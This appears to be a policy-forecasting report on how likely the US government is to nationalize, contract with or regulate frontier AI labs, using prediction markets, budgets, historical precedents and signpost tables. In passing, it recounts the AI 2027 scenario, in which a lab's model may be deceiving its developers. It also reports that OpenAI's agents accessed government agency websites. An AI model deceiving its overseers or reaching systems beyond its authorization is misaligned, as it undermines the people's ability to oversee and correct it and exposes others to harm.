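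The odds in Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized* depend heavily on how nationalization is defined. In September 2025, traders gave a 47 percent chance that at least one frontier company would undergo "hard" nationalization by 2030, and a 78 percent chance of at least "soft" nationalization. Hard nationalization requires majority ownership or comprehensive control, while soft nationalization requires measures from only two of three categories (management, operations and finance). A law that made some researchers get security clearances and made the lab share its profits with the government would count as soft nationalization, even if the lab still decided what to train and release.

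OpenAI's proposed gift of 5 percent would not meet the financial condition by itself. To meet it, the government would need more than 25 percent of the voting shares, a special share with a veto, a cap on private profits, or compulsory profit-sharing.

In July 2026, Accrue's *which companies will the us take a stake in* listed prices that implied a 16 percent chance of the government taking a stake of any size in OpenAI and a 20 percent chance for Anthropic. Anthropic's higher figure is surprising because OpenAI was discussing a gift of shares, while Anthropic denied any such talks. However, traders had bet only about $1,000 on each company, too little to make the difference meaningful.

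| Source | What would count | Probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson-Samways and Delaney | US government leads the project that builds the first AIR-10, if it arrives in the US by 2035 | 34 percent | 2025 |
| Metaculus | A government project anywhere develops the first AGI | 11 percent | October 2026 |
| Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) | Government control of any US AI company or project before 2029 | 20 percent | November 2025 |
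| Manifold | Government control of OpenAI or its main technology before 2030 | 21 percent | February 2026 |
| Manifold | Hard nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 | 47 percent | September 2025 |
| Manifold | At least soft nationalization of any frontier company by 2030 | 78 percent | September 2025 |
| CoinRithm | Nationalization of a top US lab by 2030 | 65 percent | June 2026 |

The workshop and the longer-running Metaculus questions deserve more weight than the Manifold markets because their forecasters either had relevant expertise or were part of a larger group. None of these sources gives a useful probability for lab dominance or arm's-length regulation.

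### The partnership in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in 2025, describes a middle course between private control and nationalization. It gives no probability for its story as a whole, and Lawfare introduced it to listeners as a "hypothetical narrative".

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates much of its own AI research and works more and more closely with the government. After a leak reveals that OpenBrain's latest model may be deceiving its developers, the White House expands its contract with the company and puts officials on a joint committee that oversees the company. The president considers replacing the chief executive but backs down when employees protest. The committee must then decide whether to keep using the model or slow down.

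In one of the story's two endings, the committee slows down and the president uses the Defense Production Act to give OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power. The company remains private but gains a near monopoly with the government's help.

Whether this partnership would count as government-led depends on who makes the committee's final decisions. If officials could stop training and use the finished model as they liked, it would probably belong with the single-contractor outcomes, to which the workshop gave 9 percent. If the company could outvote them, it would fall into the 66 percent. The scenario shows how a contract could turn into shared command, but it is less useful for estimating how often that would happen.

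### A path in three stages

The Cairo Review article also expects government control to increase without an early takeover, but it describes a general path without dates. In the first stage, visibility, officials require labs to report large computing clusters and security incidents and to let the government evaluate their models. In the next, conditional permission, the government gains access to training runs, restricts who can use certain models and has a say over dangerous abilities in hacking or biology.

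In the last stage before a takeover, operational integration, labs develop some models in secret for defense and intelligence agencies, keep them in secure facilities and let the government direct part of the labs' computing capacity. Outright nationalization would come only after all this failed, or after a crisis such as a Chinese breakthrough or a leap in a model's abilities that regulators discovered too late.

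This account predicted the direction of events fairly well, but the stages have not come in order. The military was using Claude on classified networks before any federal law required labs to report on their models, and no such law exists yet. Officials controlled access to Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026, then gave that control up. The order of the stages is therefore a poor guide to timing, since a government can assume a later-stage power in an emergency and then return to voluntary agreements.

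By the workshop's criterion, the path also may or may not end in a government-led project. A lab would be running one if it trained a secret model under government direction and handed over the weights, even if private shareholders still owned the lab, but not if it only reserved computing power for the military. The contributor gives no probability for either outcome.

### What the workshop could not have known

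The workshop took place before the events of 2026, several of which bear on participants' reasons. One participant doubted that AIR-10 would catch the government's attention, and four thought it might arrive before slow-moving officials could organize a project. The Fable 5 order showed that officials can act within days when they are worried about hacking. It is less clear that they would notice a model that was mainly good at AI research, especially if the lab only used it internally.

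Four participants had expected the government to prefer a supporting role, and events so far have supported them. Trump's June order ruled out compulsory licensing, and at the end of September he said he would not nationalize the labs. A passive government stake in OpenAI would also count toward the 66 percent.

Participants who expected labs to volunteer as contractors thought some would do so to avoid harsher treatment later. The Pentagon has since blacklisted Anthropic, which shows how harsh that treatment can be. But Anthropic refused to change its terms, and the labs that did sign kept control of their own training.

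Traders didn't treat the blacklisting as the start of a ruinous takeover. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, one market's estimate of Anthropic's value at its public offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion afterward, then recovered within a day or two. This is only indirect evidence about the odds of a takeover, because one that paid shareholders full price wouldn't have to lower the company's value. Traders may also have expected Anthropic to win in court, though it later lost in Washington.

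Together, these events make temporary government control over releases look more likely than it did in 2025. They give less reason to raise the 34 percent estimate, because none of them gave the government both the power to direct training and a copy of the finished model to use as it liked.

Events in 2026 also cast some doubt on the common assumption that an alarming incident will lead to a takeover. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Within days, the president signed an accord that left the labs to police themselves. This breach of the government's own systems did not lead to a takeover, though an incident that killed people might produce a very different response.

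## How does the speed of AI progress affect the outcome?

Fast progress might leave AGI in private hands, because the government would have no time to build its own project. It might also frighten officials into taking emergency control of the labs. Both predictions could be partly right, since an order to take over existing labs can take effect the same day, even if the government lacks the years it would need to build a new one.

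### Too fast to build, or too alarming to ignore

A government project would need a site, electricity, chips, engineers and usually money from Congress. If a lab is a year or two from AGI, it will probably get there first because it already has the facilities, staff and funding. Several participants in the forecasting workshop thought officials might be too slow for this reason. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that one of them added that even a consortium of existing labs would be hard to set up quickly.

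This argument applies only if the government has to build something to gain control, as it would with a new government laboratory. Officials could instead order a company to stop, continue or share a training run it has already begun.

The argument for emergency control begins with a shock, such as a destructive cyberattack or the discovery that China is about to overtake the American labs. Officials decide that ordinary rules are too slow and use powers they already have. The labs obey because the government can cut off their electricity and arrest their executives. Five of the workshop's 11 participants thought the government would be more likely to compel a lab to build a system if a military rival had very advanced AI.

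For this to happen, officials must notice the danger in time, and their orders must cover the lab's research. Workshop participants disagreed about whether officials would notice. One expected the government to be well aware of progress inside American companies. The order on Fable 5 did not cover Anthropic's research, so the company could still train its next model.

### How soon AGI might arrive

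The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as AI that a company would rather have, with no human researchers, than the world's best human researchers with no AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which would more than meet the definition of AGI.

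Their main evidence is a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was less than 4 percent in even their most aggressive model.

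The forecast depends heavily on one uncertain estimate of Anthropic's speedup. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters published quickly and warned that their model might contain errors, though they doubted that any would change their main conclusions. Their simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Forecasts have also changed quickly. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By November, the estimated speedup from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. These are different measurements, so progress may not have changed as abruptly as the comparison suggests. But a government that plans its budget a year or more ahead can't easily respond to forecasts that change this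 fast.

### How fast the government can act

Congress usually takes months to fund even programs it strongly supports. The defense spending bill for fiscal year 2026 reached the House floor on July 16, 2025 (Congressional Record, 2025). Congress finished it on February 3, 2026, four months after the fiscal year began, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Passes $839 Billion Budget for Defense*.

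The next year's bill is late too. House appropriators released their version in June 2026 (Insinna, 2026, *House appropriators release $1 trillion defense bill for FY27*), but the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the last of its spending bills until November 16. A stopgap law funds the government through December 11, according to *House defers potential shutdown with a stopgap spending bill* (Heckman, 2026). Stopgaps generally continue existing programs and forbid new ones, so they are a poor way to start an AGI project.

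If the president requested money for such a project in the next regular budget, due in February 2027, the money would normally become available in October 2027 at the earliest. A lab might already have its superhuman researcher by then, according to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

| Government action | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 | Public release, June 9, 2026 | Order, June 12, 2026 | 3 days |
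| Bank rescue | Treasury's request, September 20, 2008 | Law signed, October 3, 2008 | 2 weeks |
| Defense spending bill for 2026 | House floor, July 2025 | Final passage, February 2026 | Over 6 months |
| CHIPS Act subsidies | Bill introduced, June 2020 | Money approved, August 2022 | Over 2 years |
| Manhattan Project | Roosevelt approved full-scale construction, June 1942 | First nuclear test, July 1945 | About 3 years |
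| F-35 fighter | Lockheed won the contract, October 2001 | First squadron ready for combat, July 2015 | Nearly 14 years |

Laws can take years to produce results. Intel's main CHIPS Act award became final in November 2024, more than two years after Congress approved the money. According to the news site MeriTalk, President Trump's Golden Dome missile defense system is now due in 2035, seven years later than the administration first projected.

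The Manhattan Project was much faster, partly because Roosevelt paid for the early work from emergency funds and most members of Congress later voted for the money without knowing its purpose. Even at that speed, an AGI project approved in December 2026 would finish in January 2030. The Manhattan Project also had no American companies competing with it to build a bomb first.

Congress can move quickly in a panic. In 2008 it gave a Republican president $700 billion to rescue the banks while Democrats controlled both houses, as they will again from January 2027. That money went into existing banks. A similar sum could buy shares in a lab or pay for its computing power within weeks, but it could not produce a trained research staff or a new power plant that quickly.

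### Private spending and public budgets

In 2026, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). These plans total up to about $740 billion, nearly three-quarters of the Defense Department's funding for fiscal year 2026, which the Congressional Research Service puts at $1.01 trillion.

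The Department of Energy has a much smaller budget. It received $49.1 billion for the same year, according to its *Budget in Brief*, and the companies spend that much in about 24 days. Most of the department's 2027 request is for nuclear weapons and related work. Its Office of Science, which supports much of the national laboratories' research, would get $7.1 billion.

These comparisons exaggerate the private lead in AGI research. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and much of the computing power serves ordinary customers. But the Pentagon also has to pay soldiers and buy ships, so it can't spend its whole budget on AI. The Senate's proposed defense bill for 2027 contains $203 billion for research, development and testing, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *DEFENSE, 2027*. Even if all of that went to AI, it would be little more than a quarter of what the companies are spending.

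The Pentagon has asked for nearly $30 billion for fiscal year 2027 to modernize its own AI supercomputing (Vincent, 2026, *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*). A Pentagon official described the plan to DefenseScoop as "foundational, government-owned AI infrastructure". The full amount would be about 4 percent of the four companies' spending, but by Belfield's estimate it might buy a cluster of about 1 gigawatt.

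The Pentagon's $4.2 billion request for "sovereign" AI infrastructure depends entirely on Congress passing a separate reconciliation bill, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*. Such a bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Republicans used one in July 2025 to provide $156.2 billion for defense, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Appropriations*, but from January they will need Democratic votes to pass another.

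### Which outcomes need money from Congress?

| End state | What the government would have to do | New public money |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization | Take over the lab by law or emergency order | Compensation for the owners, then the cost of running the lab |
| Defense contractor | Sign a contract, or compel the lab to accept one | Billions for a dedicated training program; much less for access to an existing model |
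| Joint project | Persuade or order the labs to cooperate | Little if they use their own data centers; tens of billions for a large new one |
| State shareholding | Accept or buy shares | None for a gift; about $70 billion for 5 percent of OpenAI at $1.4 trillion |
| Arm's-length regulation | Pass a law or use existing powers | Salaries for testers and inspectors |
| Lab dominance | Nothing | None |

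Buying OpenAI outright would cost about $1.4 trillion, the valuation it sought in September. But the government could take control first and pay later, as it did with the railroads in the First World War. President Woodrow Wilson took them over in December 1917 under a 1916 law. Congress set the terms of compensation the following March, and the owners got their railroads back in 1920.

Without such a law, an emergency takeover might not survive in court. President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, during the Korean War, to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him less than eight weeks later because Congress had not given him that power. A court could make the government return a lab too, but eight weeks might be long enough for officials to copy the weights. If AI were improving very quickly, a temporary seizure could have permanent effects.

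Most of the cheaper options leave the lab's engineers and computers where they are. The government might compel a company to accept a defense order under Title I of the Defense Production Act. One workshop participant noted that the government had used the law during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government would still have to pay for what it ordered, and courts have not decided how far the law applies to training an AI model.

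### If AGI arrives in 2027

A private company would almost certainly build the first AGI, mostly with its own staff and with data centers that already exist or are nearly finished. A government laboratory would be too late, and so would Belfield's allied partnership, which would have to order chips well in advance. The most likely arrangement would be a mixture of what exists now: privately owned labs, voluntary testing, military contracts and occasional emergency orders.

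If AGI came soon, Trump would still be president. He has ruled out nationalizing the labs, though a serious shock could change his mind. Officials might then put several labs under a joint command without moving them, or order one lab to hand over its model. Either would fit the fear argument, although a company would still have done most of the work of building AGI.

If AGI arrived in 2027, the risk of lab dominance would also be higher. A lab could gain a long lead before Congress had given any official the power or expertise to oversee the lab's internal research. But the government could still shut the lab down, so dominance would not be the most likely outcome.

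The workshop's 34 percent estimate for a government-led project covered every AGI arrival date through 2035. If slow government is a major obstacle, as some participants thought, the probability should be lower if AGI arrives in 2027 and higher if it arrives in 2035.

### If AGI arrives in 2035

A later arrival of AGI favors strict regulation, custom defense contracts and consortia, because governments would have more time to set them up. By 2035, Congress could have created a licensing agency for AI, tested its rules and corrected the worst ones. The government could have built secure data centers and paid a lab to train a model in them. Allied countries would have had time to negotiate a joint project.

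Slower progress could also make public money more attractive to the companies. Four of the five technology companies that Quiroz-Gutierrez examined spent more on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. Investors might tolerate this for a year or two if AGI seems close. If AGI still seemed far away in 2031, a lab might accept government funding and the conditions attached to it to pay for its next data center.

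It is less clear that a later arrival of AGI would make nationalization more likely. Officials would have time to prepare a takeover, but they would also have time to find out whether milder measures worked. The labs could use the same years to hire former officials, sell their models to more agencies and make themselves harder to replace. Americans will also elect presidents in 2028 and 2032, so today's policies are a poor guide to policy in 2035.

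Even if AGI arrives late, it could arrive suddenly. In the *AI 2027* scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AI progresses from fully automating coding to superintelligence in about a year. If the same transition began in 2034, the government would have little time to create new institutions and would have to rely on those it had already built.

### How one arrangement could turn into another

A government that needs more time could order the labs to stop. The AI Futures Project's forecasters want such a slowdown, but the dates they forecast assume there won't be one. A halt of a year or two could give officials time to replace the emergency order with a regulator or a joint project. But they would be under pressure to end the halt if China kept going, and a court might overturn the order if no law authorized it.

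Contracts could lead to a joint project more gradually. The Pentagon already buys from several labs, and it could ask them to use the same secure site, then share safety tests, then divide up the research. The labs would probably resist the last step for the same reasons SEMATECH's members guarded their manufacturing processes. A foreign breakthrough might overcome that resistance.

The government could also wait until a private lab builds AGI and then nationalize it. By then the government would know which lab had succeeded, so it could concentrate on one model and the people who understood it. Officials worried about the next model would want control of the lab's computing power as well as a copy of the weights.

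Governments can also return control to companies. Anthropic regained the right to sell Fable 5 after 18 days, and the railroads' owners regained control after 26 months. The government could reverse course because its hold on power did not depend on what it had taken. A president who came to depend on a seized AGI for defense and intelligence would have much less reason to return it, and a lab would have much less reason to accept new rules once it depended on AGI for its own protection.

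## Which signposts would tell the outcomes apart?

A signpost is an observable event that is much more likely under one end state than under another. If Congress gave the Energy Department the power to start and stop a lab's training runs, that would point toward a government-led project, because regulators usually control what a company sells rather than what it researches. A new White House committee on AI would be much weaker evidence, because a president might create one under almost any end state.

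A signpost's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the event under one outcome divided by its probability under another. Richards Heuer explains the idea with a medical example in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his 1999 book for intelligence analysts. A high temperature shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness, because many illnesses cause fever. Similarly, much of the news about governments and AI shows that officials take AI seriously, but they would do so under nearly every outcome.

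### How far should one event move a forecast?

The forecasting workshop's 34 percent estimate for a US government-led project is a convenient starting point. Dividing 34 by 66 converts it to odds of about 0.52. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio gives the new odds, which can be turned back into a probability.

Suppose an event is four times as likely if the country is heading for a government-led project as it is otherwise. Seeing that event raises the odds of such a project from 0.52 to 2.06, which is a probability of 67 percent (2.06 divided by 3.06). If the event is only 1.2 times as likely, the odds rise to 0.62 and the probability to 38 percent. These ratios and all the others in the table are invented to show the arithmetic. Nobody has measured them for AI.

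| Invented case | Likelihood ratio | New probability, starting from 34 percent |
|---|---|---|
| A strong signpost appears | 4 | 67 percent |
| A weak sign appears | 1.2 | 38 percent |
| Five independent weak signs appear | 2.5 | 56 percent |
| A strong signpost fails to appear | 0.67 | 26 percent |

The last row assumes that the event had a 40 percent chance of happening by some date under a government-led project and a 10 percent chance otherwise, so the chances of it not happening were 60 percent and 90 percent. If the event's chances had been 4 percent and 1 percent, it would still have been four times as likely under a government-led project, but its absence would have lowered the forecast only to 33 percent. The absence of a rare event can therefore be very weak evidence even if its occurrence would be strong evidence.

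The row with five weak signs is the easiest to misuse, because multiplying the ratios is valid only if each sign adds new information. A newspaper leak, a chief executive's interview and a jump in a betting market might all come from the same White House meeting, in which case they count as one sign.

### Why the popular signs are weak

Heuer considers whether Iraq would retaliate after the United States bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993. In his example, which uses made-up evidence, Saddam Hussein's public statement that he would not retaliate doesn't help answer the question, because he might have said so whether or not he was planning an attack. Longer or more frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents would be better evidence, because Iraq would be more likely to make them if it was preparing an attack.

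Remarks about nationalization have the same weakness as Saddam's statement. A chief executive who predicts a partnership with the government might expect one, but might also want a contract or hope to avoid something harsher. Trump's statement in September that he would not nationalize the labs deserves a little more weight because he has the power to act on it, but he would lose nothing by changing his mind.

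A small equity stake is a weak sign because it is consistent with most of the outcomes. A government might take 5 percent of OpenAI and then leave the company alone, regulate it strictly or take it over. The stake would become informative if the shares carried a veto over training or release.

New committees attract attention too. When Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in October, he did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. According to Fortune, he said it would consult groups including consumers, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but a list that broad is compatible with almost any policy.

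The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee looks more significant because Congress created it partly to prepare for AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count it among the most notable AI provisions in the defense policy act for fiscal year 2026. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the committee's job is to write a policy for the "evaluation, adoption, governance, and risk mitigation" of AI more advanced than any that exists. But the Pentagon would need such a policy even if it only bought AGI from a private company. A recommendation that the Pentagon direct the training of a model would be a far more informative signpost than the committee's existence.

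Alarming events are also easy to mistake for signs that a government takeover has begun. The Cairo Review describes triggers for government control, such as a Chinese breakthrough, but these are possible causes of a takeover. Its contributor regards Anthropic's Mythos as an early version of another trigger, a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, yet the labs were still private eight months after Mythos was announced.

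Reading too much into weak signs can do harm. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* warns that overconfident claims about an imminent American project could become self-fulfilling, because other countries might start their own projects in response. Foreign observers are already watching, and a text from Fudan University in Shanghai describes the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as part of a move toward "direct intervention" by national security departments.

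### How intelligence analysts choose indicators

Intelligence agencies have long used lists of indicators to follow events they can't observe directly. *Indicators* (2012), a presentation by Pherson Associates, a firm that trains analysts, names five qualities of a good indicator. It should be observable, valid (it measures what people think it measures), reliable (different observers would read it the same way), stable (people can compare it over time) and unique (it points to only one outcome).

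"The government is getting closer to the labs" fails most of these tests. Two people could follow the same news for a year and disagree about whether it had happened. "A federal official has written authority to stop a training run at OpenAI" is a much better signpost because people can check it against a document.

The firm also recommends a way to discard weak indicators. Analysts write mutually exclusive scenarios across the top of a table and possible indicators down the side. They rate how likely each indicator is under each scenario, from highly likely to highly unlikely, then drop those with few "unlikely" ratings because they would not be surprising under most scenarios. Rising spending on AI data centers would be dropped because it is likely under all six end states. Analysts would keep an indicator such as "the government supplies most of a lab's revenue," which would be very surprising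 under lab dominance.

Some useful indicators are counterintuitive. The presentation lists a decline in gang violence as a possible sign that one gang has come to dominate an area. Similarly, if Washington and the labs stopped quarreling in public, it could mean that the government had won control, that the labs had captured their overseers, or that both sides had accepted sensible rules. To tell these apart, observers would have to find out who had given way.

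*Indicators or Signposts of Change*, a set of notes on a technique in the CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer*, recommends making a separate list of signposts for each hypothesis and reviewing the lists regularly. This lets people who disagree argue about shared criteria instead of each other's judgment. Someone who expects nationalization and someone who expects regulation could agree now on what would change their minds, before something happens that one of them might want to explain away.

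The evidence that these methods improve forecasts is mixed. In a 2018 experiment, David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami compared intelligence analysts who had learned Heuer's method with colleagues who used no particular method. The trained analysts were better at judging which information was useful, but their final probabilities were slightly less accurate. Averaging several analysts' estimates helped more. A table of signposts is therefore probably more useful for deciding what to watch than for setting exact probabilities.

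Pherson Associates also warns that targets of monitoring learn the indicators and adapt. If observers watched for a government-appointed director, a lab could accept an "adviser" whom nobody dared to overrule. Signposts based on who makes a decision are harder to evade than those based on job titles.

### What RAND's scenarios suggest watching

*AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023), from the research organization RAND, describes four worlds that differ in who controls AI. In one, American companies direct almost all research spending and attract most of the technical talent, while the government hopes to buy what they invent. In another, the government takes over and gains a monopoly over AI computing, data centers, algorithms and talent, perhaps together with allies such as Britain.

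In RAND's scenario, rapid progress and fear of a catastrophe set off the takeover. Both were present in 2026, but private companies still directed most of the money and employed most of the researchers. It is therefore better to measure a takeover by who pays the researchers and owns the computers than by how worried people are.

The other two worlds are a surprise Chinese breakthrough and a consortium of governments, companies and universities from many countries. The Chinese breakthrough is an event rather than a lasting arrangement, so it could lead to a takeover, a consortium or more contracts for private labs. Analysts would have to rewrite these scenarios before using them in the Pherson table, which requires mutually exclusive outcomes.

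In 2025, RAND published eight more scenarios about AGI and world power, intended to stimulate policymakers' thinking. A summary by geopolitic.ro (2025) describes "The New '90s", in which centralized development of AGI might strengthen the United States, and "Cold War 2", in which decentralized development could help its rivals, especially China. Centralization alone would not show who was in charge, because a joint government project and a dominant private lab would both concentrate AGI in one place. In "The Corked Bottle", a large-scale AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development, so even a disaster would not necessarily be a sign of nationalization.

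*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a RAND exercise in which participants responded to the arrival of AGI in a scenario called Two Moonshots. Participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's normal processes. People in an exercise may be bolder than officials who have to live with the results. But if real officials reasoned the same way, the first sign of a takeover would probably be an emergency order rather than a bill in Congress.

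RAND's company-led world falls short of lab dominance because the companies sell to the government and don't defy it. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) comes closer, with five scenarios that explore futures including "corporate power consolidation".

### Ten signposts and their readings in December 2026

For each event, the table lists the outcome it would favor most and the outcome it would count against most. A "government-led project" can be a nationalized lab, a joint project or a contractor that trains a model under government direction.

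| Signpost | Favors | Counts against | Reading in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can start and stop a lab's training runs | Government-led project | Arm's-length regulation | No known standing power |
| The government keeps a frontier model's weights and can use them as it likes | Defense contractor | Arm's-length regulation | Some copies on classified systems, with limits on use |
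| The government supplies over half of a lab's revenue | Defense contractor | Lab dominance | Under 1 percent at OpenAI, judging by public contracts |
| All of a lab's researchers need security clearances | Joint project | Arm's-length regulation | Only for classified work |
| The government classifies a lab's training methods | Nationalization | Arm's-length regulation | None announced |
| A government-appointed director can veto training or release | State shareholding | Lab dominance | None known at a frontier lab |
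| The law requires approval before every frontier release | Arm's-length regulation | Lab dominance | Voluntary testing only |
| Rival labs pool computing power to train one model | Joint project | Arm's-length regulation | Donated computing for science only |
| A lab pays a penalty large enough to change its behavior | Arm's-length regulation | Lab dominance | Anthropic blacklisted; no large safety fine known |
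| A lab defies a lawful order at no cost | Lab dominance | Nationalization | No known case |

Government power over training is the strongest sign of a government-led project, because the workshop's definition requires it. The power counts even if officials never use it. But a safety regulator might also be able to halt training, much as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor. If officials could stop a run only when a lab broke published rules, that would point to strict regulation. If they could also decide when a run began and what it was for, the lab would be working for the government.

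The location of a model's weights is a weaker sign of who controls it than it seems, because a contract can restrict what the Pentagon does with a model on its own servers.

In June 2026, Trump moved the military's suppliers somewhat closer to the contractor outcome. His *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told national security agencies to ensure that no company could disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations describes this as a ban on "kill switches". Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The ban gives the government more control over models it has already received, but no say in how labs train new ones.

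The same memorandum told agencies to help "willing" companies protect their technology, including by vetting their staff. Because labs can decline this help, it is a weak sign of government control. A rule that every researcher must hold a clearance would be a much stronger sign, since no lab would choose that for commercial reasons. Trump also asked for a plan for high-security AI computing facilities, but the government could use those either to train its own models or to run models it had bought.

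Classified training methods would be a strong sign because the government can normally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, not a private company's discoveries. Nuclear weapons are an exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is "Restricted Data" from the moment anyone creates it, even in a private laboratory. If Congress extended that rule to AI, a lab's own research notes could become classified.

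Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) that the Pentagon study whether to borrow from the rules on Restricted Data to limit the spread of AGI. The study would also assess the value of a "centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to build AGI and look for gaps in the Pentagon's legal authority to handle an AGI crisis. The proposal is a weak sign, because members offer hundreds of amendments to the annual defense bill and a study wouldn't commit anyone to act. If officials found gaps in their authority and asked Congress for power over the labs' training, that would be much stronger evidence.

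If labs needed approval to release models, that would point to regulation, particularly if published standards decided which models passed. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, published by Rep. Obernolte's office (2026), provided for licensed organizations to audit frontier developers. Such audits would be a clearer sign of regulation if failing one could keep a model off the market. The kind of self-regulatory body that Daws says Clayton may allow would also point to regulation if membership were compulsory.

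The size and source of a penalty both matter. A lab might pay California's maximum fine without changing anything. The Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic hurt far more, but it arose from a dispute over contract terms rather than the enforcement of published safety rules. It is therefore evidence against lab dominance, but only weak evidence for arm's-length regulation.

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use does not meet the last signpost either, because the company was turning down contract terms, not defying an order. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5, Anthropic complied the same day. To meet the signpost, a lab would have to ignore an order that courts had upheld, then keep its customers, data centers and government contracts. Even that would be ambiguous if officials had decided that enforcement wasn't worth the trouble.

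Several of these signposts would probably appear together. A president who put a lab under military direction might require clearances, classify its methods and move the weights within a week. An observer who treated these as three independent signs would become far too confident, because they would mostly be evidence of one decision.

### Which signs would stay secret?

Laws, fines and board appointments are usually public. The government could hide the other signposts more easily. A classified contract could let officials stop a training run or require a copy of the weights, and an order to classify research might itself be secret. Trump's June memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days. Officials can also withdraw unclassified information after publishing it. According to The Cairo Review, the Commerce Department soon took down a page about its testing agreements with Google,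 Microsoft and xAI.

The strongest signs of a government-led project are thus easier to hide than those of regulation, so someone who counts only public events will probably underestimate the government's role. In the earlier example with invented numbers, the forecast fell from 34 to 26 percent if a strong signpost never appeared. If the public would learn of such an event only a quarter of the time, not seeing it should lower the forecast only to 32 percent.

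Heuer advises analysts to ask what they should see if a hypothesis were true, and to notice when it is missing. In 1942, for example, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, suspected a secret bomb project and wrote to Stalin. A similar halt in publishing would be a weaker clue now, because frontier labs already keep their best methods secret for commercial reasons.

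Other traces would be harder to erase. A lab that suddenly needed security clearances for its whole research staff would lose foreign employees and advertise for American citizens. A secure training site would need a lot of electricity and thousands of construction workers. Together, these signs would be hard to explain as ordinary commercial growth, though they wouldn't prove who was in command.

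Share sales would also make the government's spending more visible. American accounting rules require a public company to disclose when one customer supplies at least 10 percent of its revenue, and the whole federal government counts as one customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to sell shares, so the disclosure might reveal a large secret contract to investors even if the company could not describe the work. It would not show whether the government had gained any control over training.

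### Dates to watch

| Date | Event | What would be a strong sign |
|---|---|---|
| December 11, 2026 | Stopgap federal funding expires | Money for the government to train a frontier model |
| Around the end of 2026 | Congress normally completes the annual defense policy bill | A Pentagon-led AGI project, or a ban on blacklisting labs over contract terms |
| January 2027 | New York's RAISE Act takes effect and Democrats take control of Congress | A large penalty, or a serious attempt to require approval for releases |
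| February 1, 2027 | The president's budget for fiscal year 2028 is due | A request for tens of billions of dollars for an AGI project |
| About February 12, 2027 | The Super Intelligence Force's report is due | A request for legal power over training or release |
| About September 2027 | The Pentagon is due to review its policy on autonomous weapons | Looser rules that widen what a lab's contract allows |
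| October 1, 2027 | Fiscal year 2028 begins | The first regular funding for a new AGI project |

The February report may attract the most attention, because the task force is supposed to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan reports that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, are also running a working group on the accord the labs signed in September.

Another voluntary pledge would barely change the forecast, since the administration has already shown that it prefers such pledges. A proposal for a regulator that could fine labs would raise the probability of arm's-length regulation. If the task force asked for authority to direct training runs, the probability of a government-led project should rise sharply, even before Congress voted. A late report would change the forecast very little, because governments often miss deadlines.

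A less obvious signpost is the review of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy. Trump's June memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by early September 2026, and a review every year after that. Because OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons depends partly on department policy, a change in that policy could give the military more say over terms of use without a new negotiation with the lab.

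Some of the most informative events have no set date. The full D.C. Circuit could agree to rehear Anthropic's case at any time. A ruling for Anthropic would make it safer for a lab to refuse military terms, while a ruling for the Pentagon would confirm that refusal can be very expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic could also complete their share sales, and their filings would have to describe any special rights the government held in either company.
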